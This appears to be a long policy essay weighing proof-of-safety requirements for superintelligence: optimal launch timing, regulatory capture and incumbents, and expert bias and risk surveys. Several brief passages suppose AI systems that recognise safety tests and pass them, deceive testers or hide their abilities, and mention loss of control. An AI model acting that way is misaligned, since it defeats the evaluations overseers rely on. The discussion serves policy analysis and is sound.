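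Jones's planner chooses between using the AI and not using it, and cannot wait for more research. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if investment in safety can reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimated what that investment might be worth. At the usual value of a life, an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even if people gave no weight to future generations. Some of that money could pay for better tests, which would raise *d* and make waiting more useful.

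### When waiting costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence famous, challenges the idea that waiting is the safe choice. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

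Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

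These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for safety research, the best delay depends on how dangerous the system is at the start and how fast the research reduces the danger. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
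| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The top row matches the case in which *d* is zero. Waiting without safety progress gains nothing, and people die in the meantime. But if people value the future less, counting each year 3% less than the one before, then at a starting risk of 50% or more and with no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

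Some of the launches the model recommends are still very dangerous. In a version that allows for better lives after the launch and some dislike of gambling with one's life, if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, people who start with a 50% risk launch when it has fallen to about 21%. The regulators that Wasil and colleagues imagine would not come close to approving a launch at that risk.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research will speed up once developers have the real system to study. In many of his scenarios, they should build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ball and Tegmark would each agree with part of this plan, which allows the building that Ball says is necessary for learning but keeps the finished system from the public, as Tegmark's regulator would.

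Bostrom then compares a fixed delay with a policy of testing the system repeatedly and deciding on the results. People did better with tests in all eight of his scenarios. In one, tests lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduced the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increased the risk. An affirmative safety requirement works more like the testing policy than like a moratorium of fixed length, because a developer with good evidence can proceed early. But Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test one time in five, whereas a system that recognised the tests might never fail.

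Bostrom also says that his choice to leave out future generations matters a great deal. He cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and future people count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the newer paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges a conflict among people alive today too, since the old and the sick gain more from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

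### Lost benefits and entrenched rules

Critics can also appeal to irreversibility, because the deaths of patients during a delay are irreversible. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a decision may be irreversible. The two-period model already includes the lost benefit, as *B*, but assumes that the wait ends on time.

Ball doubts that it would. He told Tegmark that the FDA built its system around large trials because scientists once thought a disease was much the same in everyone. They now know that cancers differ between patients and that many patients need personal treatments, which large trials are poorly suited to testing. The system is hard to change because the companies that run the trials depend on it.

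If a rule meant to last one year lasts 38, as long as the Delaney Clause applied to pesticide residues, the lost benefit is 38 times as large, and the loss the rule guards against must be 38 times as large to justify it. At a 1% risk, that loss would have to be about 3,800 times a year's benefit instead of 99. A strict requirement is therefore easier to justify if it expires unless Congress renews it, because lawmakers then keep the option to change their minds.

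Releasing a product creates entrenched interests too. alont gives the example of lead in petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s and defended for about 50 years while evidence of poisoning accumulated. A company with a billion users would have at least as much reason to resist a recall.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A more philosophical objection is that the argument can justify anything. If *L* is large enough, the formula favours waiting at any probability above zero, as long as waiting might teach something. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A rule that let them win would stop much harmless science.

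Physicists could answer fears about particle colliders with evidence, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. It is still reasonable to ask, as Sachs does, for some credible support before a danger enters the formula, because otherwise anyone could stop a project by inventing a disaster.

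There can also be enormous stakes on both sides. Jones found that when people give the distant future almost as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero if AI only makes them richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would live longer. So the size of the future alone does not refute the critique.

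Few advocates of strict proof rely on tiny probabilities, however. Labenz, who also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, said he could not see any argument that would bring his own estimate below 1%. Even Ball's 0.01% is not tiny by the standards of safety engineering. It equals the NRC's yearly benchmark for reactor core damage, an accident that would kill far fewer people than an AI takeover.

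### A halt in one country

Waiting prevents a disaster only if nobody else causes it. Ball told Tegmark that a country would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not, and Labenz, though he signed the Statement, agreed that a ban in one country carries real competitive risks. If there is a probability *q* that a rival releases an equally dangerous system during the wait, the bar in the model has to be divided by 1 − *q*. At a 1% risk, the bar rises from 99 to 198 if *q* is 50%, and to 990 if *q* is 90%. If the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting achieves nothing.

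The calculation assumes that either both systems are dangerous or neither is. If each country's system might fail independently of the other, a country that waits still removes its own share of the risk. A proof requirement would also slow a country less than a ban on development, because its companies could keep building and studying systems they could not yet release.

Tegmark thinks *q* is low for superintelligence. He distinguishes a race for economic and military strength, which countries win with tools they can control, from a race to release something nobody can control. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to stay out of the second race because it would lose power too. In support, he told Ball that Elon Musk had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China, and that the country issued its first AI regulations within about a month.

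This is weak evidence, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media in January 2023, and the rules that followed the meeting dealt largely with what chatbots may say. According to Labenz, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the Statement. That is better evidence, but the signature does not bind the Chinese government. Unless governments can check what is happening in each other's data centres, an American regulator would have to guess *q* before deciding how long it was worth waiting.

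## Whether proof requirements protect large incumbents

Critics also say a proof requirement would help the largest AI companies by keeping smaller rivals out of the market. Ball made this point to Tegmark about drug trials, and in 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made it about Anthropic. This complaint is hard to combine with the charge that the requirement is a ban, because a ban would stop the largest companies too.

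### How a safety rule can keep rivals out

The cost of a safety case depends mostly on the model, not on how many people use it. If testing, auditors and paperwork for one model cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 40% for a company with $50 million. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, says large companies can also absorb legal and insurance costs that startups generally cannot. He was criticising state laws on AI in hiring and lending, and gave no figures.

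The importance of these costs depends on a newcomer's other expenses. If training a frontier model costs $500 million, a $20 million safety case adds 4%, and the price of computing is a much bigger obstacle. But for a small firm that spends $200,000 adapting an existing model for hospitals, the same safety case would cost a hundred times the development budget. Fixed costs are therefore a greater threat to companies that customise models than to would-be rivals of OpenAI.

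Large companies can also influence the tests. Officials need advice from people who have built frontier models, and most of those people work for a few companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to develop shared safety practices. Those practices may be good, but they are likely to resemble what the founders already do. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's leaked bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, which could give companies influence over the testers too.

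Lawmakers often exempt existing products or companies from new requirements, which can protect them from competition for decades. When Congress began licensing American airlines in 1938, it gave permanent certificates to 16 large carriers based on their existing service. A newcomer had to show that the public needed another airline, and the existing ones could object. The regulator licensed no new major carrier in the next 40 years, while mergers reduced the original 16 to about ten.

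In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get it, using the airlines as an example. A few companies each gain a great deal from a rule that keeps out competitors, so they lobby hard for it, while few of the millions of customers resist because each loses only a little. This is the best-known theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

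Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists in the American South backed laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because they could sell alcohol without competition. In AI, the researchers who fear extinction would be the Baptists and the leading companies would be the bootleggers. But even if a safety rule enriched a company such as Anthropic, the researchers could still be right about the danger, and the rule might still prevent a catastrophe.

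### A ban and a moat at once

Trump and Sacks have made opposite predictions about how regulation would affect the leading companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Trump asked why the companies' leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said in November that the large companies could easily afford the rules. They may have had different rules in mind, but critics have to choose between these predictions for any single rule, because a test that nobody can pass blocks the large companies too, and a test that the large companies can pass is an expensive licence rather than a ban.

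Both charges can still be true if the rule treats some products or companies differently. For example, a law might exempt every model already on sale and require a proof of safety for new models that no company can supply. The leading companies could not release anything better, but they could keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could match them. Congress could avoid this by exempting models by capability instead of release date. Any company could then sell a model no more capable than those already on the market, and the leaders would probably lose their advantage as others caught up.

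A requirement might also begin as a ban and later become a barrier to entry. Suppose nobody can test for loss of control until 2032, and the test then costs $300 million. By then the largest companies would have spent years studying unreleased systems, and they might own much of the data the test requires.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in medicine. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of a newer drug often had to repeat the original maker's trials. A law passed that year let the company rely on those trials if it showed that its copy delivered the same ingredient to the body in the same way. Generic drugs rose from about 19% of American prescriptions to about 90%. An AI regulator could likewise let a firm that customises a tested model rely on the original developer's evidence. This would work less well than for drugs, because a generic contains the same active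 ingredient as the original, whereas retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

The kind of evidence that regulators accept could matter even more than its cost. A company that runs its model on its own computers can point to its filters, monitoring and power to close accounts, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot rely on these safeguards, since users can remove them. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the same requirement could allow the first company to get approval but amount to a ban for the second. Exempting small firms would not solve this, because some publishers of open models are very large companies, such as Meta.

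Ball told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, that he first entered the field partly to defend open models. He feared that a few AI companies could become too powerful, perhaps with a market value of $50 trillion, and compared them to the family-owned conglomerates that dominate South Korea's economy. He thought widely available models might prevent this, but was willing to consider that open source might turn out to be "actually terrible". If a published model would help amateurs make weapons, a rule that blocked its release would serve its purpose, though customers would still lose an alternative to the large companies.

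Ball's argument about a sanctioned monopoly describes the clearest case of a ban protecting a particular group. If a ban on superintelligence let one approved group continue the research, only that group would have advanced systems and staff who understood them. Officials deciding whether to lift the ban would depend on the group's evidence, and the group might prefer to keep its monopoly.

Something like this happened with nuclear power. Under a 1946 law, only the US government could own reactors, and it hired General Electric and Westinghouse to run laboratories and develop reactors. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. The two companies later supplied about four-fifths of the 104 power reactors operating in the country in 2010. They might have led the market anyway, because they already made most of America's generators and turbines.

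A government could license several groups to do the research, as it does with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and publish their findings. More groups would mean more competition but also more places from which a dangerous system could escape or be stolen. Publishing the findings could also help others build the system that the ban was meant to prevent. Ball's objection therefore raises a real conflict between safety and competition, but it applies mainly to a ban on building. If companies could build systems freely and had to prove safety only before release, the government would not have to choose who did the research.

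### The evidence from Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some of the best recent evidence on how a technology rule affects small firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

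Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them. In the following months, developers launched new apps at about half the previous rate. They calculated that the law would reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

A hospital choosing an AI supplier might, like the websites, prefer a large company that seems less likely to break the law. But the GDPR covered almost everyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including people who developed apps alone. The frontier AI laws cover only a handful of companies, in a market that was concentrated before the laws passed. The European studies are therefore good evidence against requiring proof of safety for all AI products, but much weaker evidence against requiring it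 only for the most capable models.

Exempting small firms can leave mid-sized ones with the heaviest burden, though. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated that between 2002 and 2014, American employers spent an average of about 1.3% of their wage bill on staff who deal with regulation. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees, probably because smaller ones benefited from exemptions and larger ones could spread the cost. An AI company that had just outgrown an exemption could be in the worst position.

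### Size thresholds

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Companies above the computing threshold but with less revenue still have to publish some information and report serious incidents. The federal FRONTIER Act would also vary duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused on a handful of companies.

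Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that startups dispute that revenue limits free them from higher compliance burdens. One reason may be that large customers ask suppliers for the same documents whether or not the law requires them. A startup that expects to cross the limit soon would also have to prepare early.

Alliance for the Future objected to New York's RAISE Act for almost the opposite reason. It argued that efficient teams can now build models as capable as older ones that cost far more to train, so a threshold based on training cost would exempt some equally dangerous systems. Yet the group also predicted that the act would reinforce the dominance of the largest firms. Exempting their cheaper rivals should weaken that dominance, although the act could still hurt developers of open models above the threshold.

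Computing thresholds become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, the law covers more companies than legislators intended. If the price halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost about $12 million in 2030. Developers also find ways to get the same abilities with less computing, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. California partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review the law's definitions each year, though only legislators can change them.

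Ball told Wiblin that his remedy is to regulate companies instead of models. A threshold based on a company's revenue or research spending would cover its products however it trained them. It would also exempt startups more reliably, but it would miss a small company that downloaded a powerful model and removed its safeguards. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by having a government laboratory test small developers' models at public expense, which would spare them most of the fixed cost.

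### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still led a council of presidential advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) quotes him accusing the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability. But Lyons thinks that special liability rules for AI help large companies for much the same reasons as licensing does, and he would rely on general law.

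Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They argued that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs objected to an alleged agreement among rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley opposed an exemption because he thought the companies could use it to collude.

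The plaintiffs' distinction follows a long-standing rule. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for restrictions on truckers, because people may ask the government for laws even when they want to hurt a competitor. A binding safety requirement would therefore solve a legal problem for companies that want to slow down together. Lobbying for one would also be a lawful way to seek the kind of protection Stigler described.

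At the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt and says that the risks can be made very small but never zero. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
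- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The law would limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

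The plan is stricter than Anthropic's leaked bill, but the phrase "unacceptable risk" leaves open which side would have to prove its case. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and he added that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so most custom models would be exempt unless Congress defined "frontier" broadly. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. Sacks's objection would become stronger the more closely a law followed those advocates.

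Sacks's point about fixed costs applies best to the assessments, tests and resident evaluators. The waiting period, which Amodei suggests might last 60 to 90 days, would probably set the leaders back most, because they have the best models to use in research and their rivals could catch up in the meantime. A limit on the whole industry's progress would keep the leader ahead if it held every company to the same rate of improvement, but it could let the others draw level if it set one ceiling for everyone.

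OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. This affirmative safety requirement would apply to the most capable AI systems and would bind the leading companies first.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call for a slower pace may be sincere but would also give the leading companies useful time to deal with the imbalances that rapid progress has created. Anthropic says it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, because the company loses time while its rivals can continue, but it doesn't show who would gain if everyone had to slow down.

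Other large companies have spent heavily to stop binding rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI all criticised or opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Fifteen months later, Brockman put his name to OpenAI's proposal for limits. The companies' opposition suggests that strict rules do not reliably protect them, although a company can oppose one rule and profit from another.

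Some people want stronger regulation because they suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The companies have shaped the rules even without a law. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would do much of the policing themselves.

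## Unelected experts and the charge of ideological bias

A binding safety requirement would give officials and their advisers the decisions that the voluntary accord leaves to the companies. Critics raise two separate objections to this. The first is that these people would decide which AI systems may exist even though nobody elected them. The second is that they would come from a small community that has ties to the effective altruism movement and its funders and already believes that AI may end humanity. Evidence about effective altruism does not bear on the first objection, because a neutral regulator would still be unelected. A more democratic procedure would not necessarily answer the second.

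### How officials get the power to refuse

Congress seldom decides individual cases. It usually passes a statute that sets a goal and names an agency to fill in the details. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has not struck down a law for delegating too much since the 1930s. In June 2025 the Court upheld the fund that subsidises phone service, although the Federal Communications Commission, with the help of a private company, sets the charges that pay for it.

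An agency that writes a rule usually has to publish a draft and respond to the main public comments, and anyone the rule harms can sue. Starting in 1984, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means.

If Congress required approval for models that pose "an unreasonable risk of catastrophe" and the agency decided that mass layoffs were a catastrophe, a court would interpret the word independently and would probably disagree. The Supreme Court also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance. In 2022 it applied that rule to stop the EPA from using an old law to move electricity generation away from coal. Both doctrines would make it harder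 for an AI regulator to drift from preventing catastrophes to protecting jobs, which is what Ball fears.

Courts give much less protection against a bad technical judgement. If the agency refused to approve a model because it might deceive its testers, a judge would mainly ask whether officials had considered the evidence and explained their decision rationally. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", and *Loper Bright* did not change that. Congress can also deliberately leave a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word such as "reasonable". Officials' beliefs therefore matter most on questions where the science is weakest.

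### Who says yes

In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Ball said the main disagreement was that Tegmark's regime would "require some group of people to say affirmatively yes" before anyone could act. But some unelected group decides under every arrangement. Under liability, a judge and jury decide after the harm, and without any rule, company managers decide. After Sam Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "Nobody elected Altman" either.

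Ball's objection is stronger if it concerns the reach of the decision. When one company's managers hold a model back, a rival can still release something similar, but a regulator's refusal binds everyone. That difference also makes company decisions riskier when a release could harm the whole world, because the least cautious company then decides for everybody. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 41%.

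Ball also told Tegmark that the Constitution's framers distrusted raw popular will, and made new laws hard to pass because laws come from people with a monopoly on legitimate violence. He told 80,000 Hours that a democratic government is meant to be reactive, responding to the people's impulses. By autumn 2026 the public's impulse on AI was fairly clear. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

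The founders' design is a good reason to make supporters of licensing win both houses of Congress and the president's signature, but a weaker reason to oppose a licensing law enacted that way. It counts more heavily against officials who claim new powers under old statutes, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

### Nine justices and a panel of stakeholders

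In the thought experiment he put to Tegmark, Ball imagined the nine justices voting in public on whether a beneficial GPT-7 was likely to take over the world. He expected them to approve the model unanimously. But he thought a panel of stakeholders might block the same model if they had to decide whether it was good for the economy, might cost jobs or might be dangerous in some vaguer way.

Congress could not give the justices this job, because the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding disputes between parties. More importantly, Ball changed both the voters and the question. Union representatives who could vote only on the risk of a takeover would have little honest basis for blocking a model because it eliminated jobs, and justices asked to judge its effect on the economy would be guessing. Ball's confidence therefore seems to come mostly from the narrow question. It cannot come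 from expertise, because the justices are not experts on AI.

The wording of the question also favours release. A justice who had no idea whether a model was "likely to take over the world" would vote no, and the company could release it. If the question were whether the company had shown that it could control the model, the same justice might vote to block the release. So the experiment supports a short list of harms but does not test an affirmative safety requirement, under which justices would have to answer the second question.

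### The charge against effective altruism

Effective altruism grew out of a charitable pledge that two Oxford philosophers launched in 2009. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of them came to see advanced AI as a grave danger and took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a 2024 survey, 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

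The Pentagon attacked effective altruism directly in September 2026, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called its ideology "dangerous". Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

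The charge is older than this campaign. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, a From the New World piece attacking SB 1047, describes effective altruism as "a large non-profit network motivated by doomsday scenarios" and points out that the "EA-funded" Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

Other critics want more regulation, but by different people. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a government that ignores aviation engineers and leaves drone safety to "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" who fear that superintelligent dogs will fly drones into people. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Hegseth and Williams can both be partly right, because the movement includes campaigners and company employees.

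Good evidence supports the funding claims. The movement's largest funder is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy money was helping to pay the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices. That December, it reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

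But SB 1047 had two other sponsors. Economic Security Project Action campaigns against concentrated economic power, and Encode Justice was a youth group that began by opposing biased algorithms. The Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, got most of its money from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. The Statement's signatories range from Steve Bannon to religious leaders and do not belong to a single ideological community. This breadth does not completely answer the charge, because a broad coalition can demand a standard that a much smaller group then writes.

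The critics have a stronger case on the staffing of government testing bodies. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions. VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to his links with effective altruism. By September 2026, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, another former OpenAI researcher, became chief scientist of the British institute. He puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, according to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

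Neither man worked only among people who shared his views. The American institute's director was a former White House economic adviser. The British institute began in 2023 as a task force whose advisers included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Neither institute could block a release, but under an affirmative safety requirement, the beliefs of the experts reviewing a model might keep it off the market.

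### What AI researchers think

If most AI researchers shared these fears, a panel that took them seriously would be representative, even if effective altruists had paid for some of the research. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% of respondents opposed a halt to research on human-level AI that would last until people could fully control it. Opinion may have moved less than these figures suggest, because someone can support a slowdown and still oppose such a halt.

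For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. An Australian bank paid for the work, so effective altruist funding cannot explain the result. However, the study counted either a $100 billion financial loss or a million deaths as a catastrophe. It therefore shows that experts expect serious trouble, which is a much weaker finding than if they expected extinction.

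The usual evidence on extinction risk is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy. The group invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

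Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an AI doomer's perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the researchers asked about catastrophic outcomes in four different ways. The median estimate was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the fourth.

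That answers a complaint about one badly worded question, but all four asked for a percentage, and the format can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply to the survey. Researchers still use it as a yardstick, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the survey's results with the answers of 241 AI models.

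Estimates vary much more between groups than between the survey's four questions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of about 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety community gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Before a public discussion of the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50%.

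These differences would matter a great deal on a licensing panel. Suppose the law allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and each member started from one of these estimates. To bring each member's estimate within that limit, the company's evidence would have to be more likely if the system were safe than if it were dangerous, by the factor in the last column.

| Group | Median estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
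|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 4 times |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | 31 times |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 53 times |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 333 times |
| Harvard audience | About 50% | About 1,000 times |

If safe systems always passed a certain test, a dangerous one could pass it one time in four and still satisfy the superforecaster, but only one time in 333 to satisfy the safety leader. The groups were answering somewhat different questions about AI in general, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show how the choice of panel can change the standard of proof by a factor of almost 100 without any change to the law. At the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control, every figure in the last column would be about a hundred times higher.

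This is the strongest version of the complaint about bias. It applies least where people can measure the danger directly, because an optimist and a pessimist would draw much the same conclusion from 3,000 failed attacks on a filter. It applies most to loss of control, where no existing test is strong enough to make their estimates agree.

### Whose consensus

The "broad scientific consensus" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires could mean agreement among everyone who publishes on AI, among specialists in AI safety, or among scientists with no stake in the outcome. Specialists know the most about the problem, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. People who build AI systems probably tend to be more hopeful than average, and many own shares in their employers.

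Given the 2023 figures, no group could announce a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, since half of the respondents put the danger at 5% or more. There was no consensus that it would be disastrous either. The decision would therefore depend on which side bore the burden of proof, because continued disagreement would count against that side.

Governments have already tried to organise expert opinion on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped write, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. Such a report can record where experts disagree, but someone else would have to decide how much agreement is enough. Critics could also point out that Bengio signed the Statement.

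Experts who disagree about extinction may still agree on a smaller question, such as whether a particular test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. Ball himself relies on such agreement when he predicts that companies would run a good safety test without any law, because he assumes that enough "credible people" support the test. He does not explain who counts as credible.

### Other ways to choose the judges

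Supporters of a safety requirement reply that its opponents have interests too. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. Company experts have a reason to play down the danger, which makes their warnings more persuasive. *Will AI kill us all* notes that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Sceptics could answer that such warnings also make a company's products sound powerful.

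American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can grant waivers, as the White House did for Sacks. Because the rule covers only financial interests, a researcher who owned no shares but was certain that AI would kill everyone would have no conflict of interest under it. For advisory committees, a 1972 statute also requires a fair balance of viewpoints.

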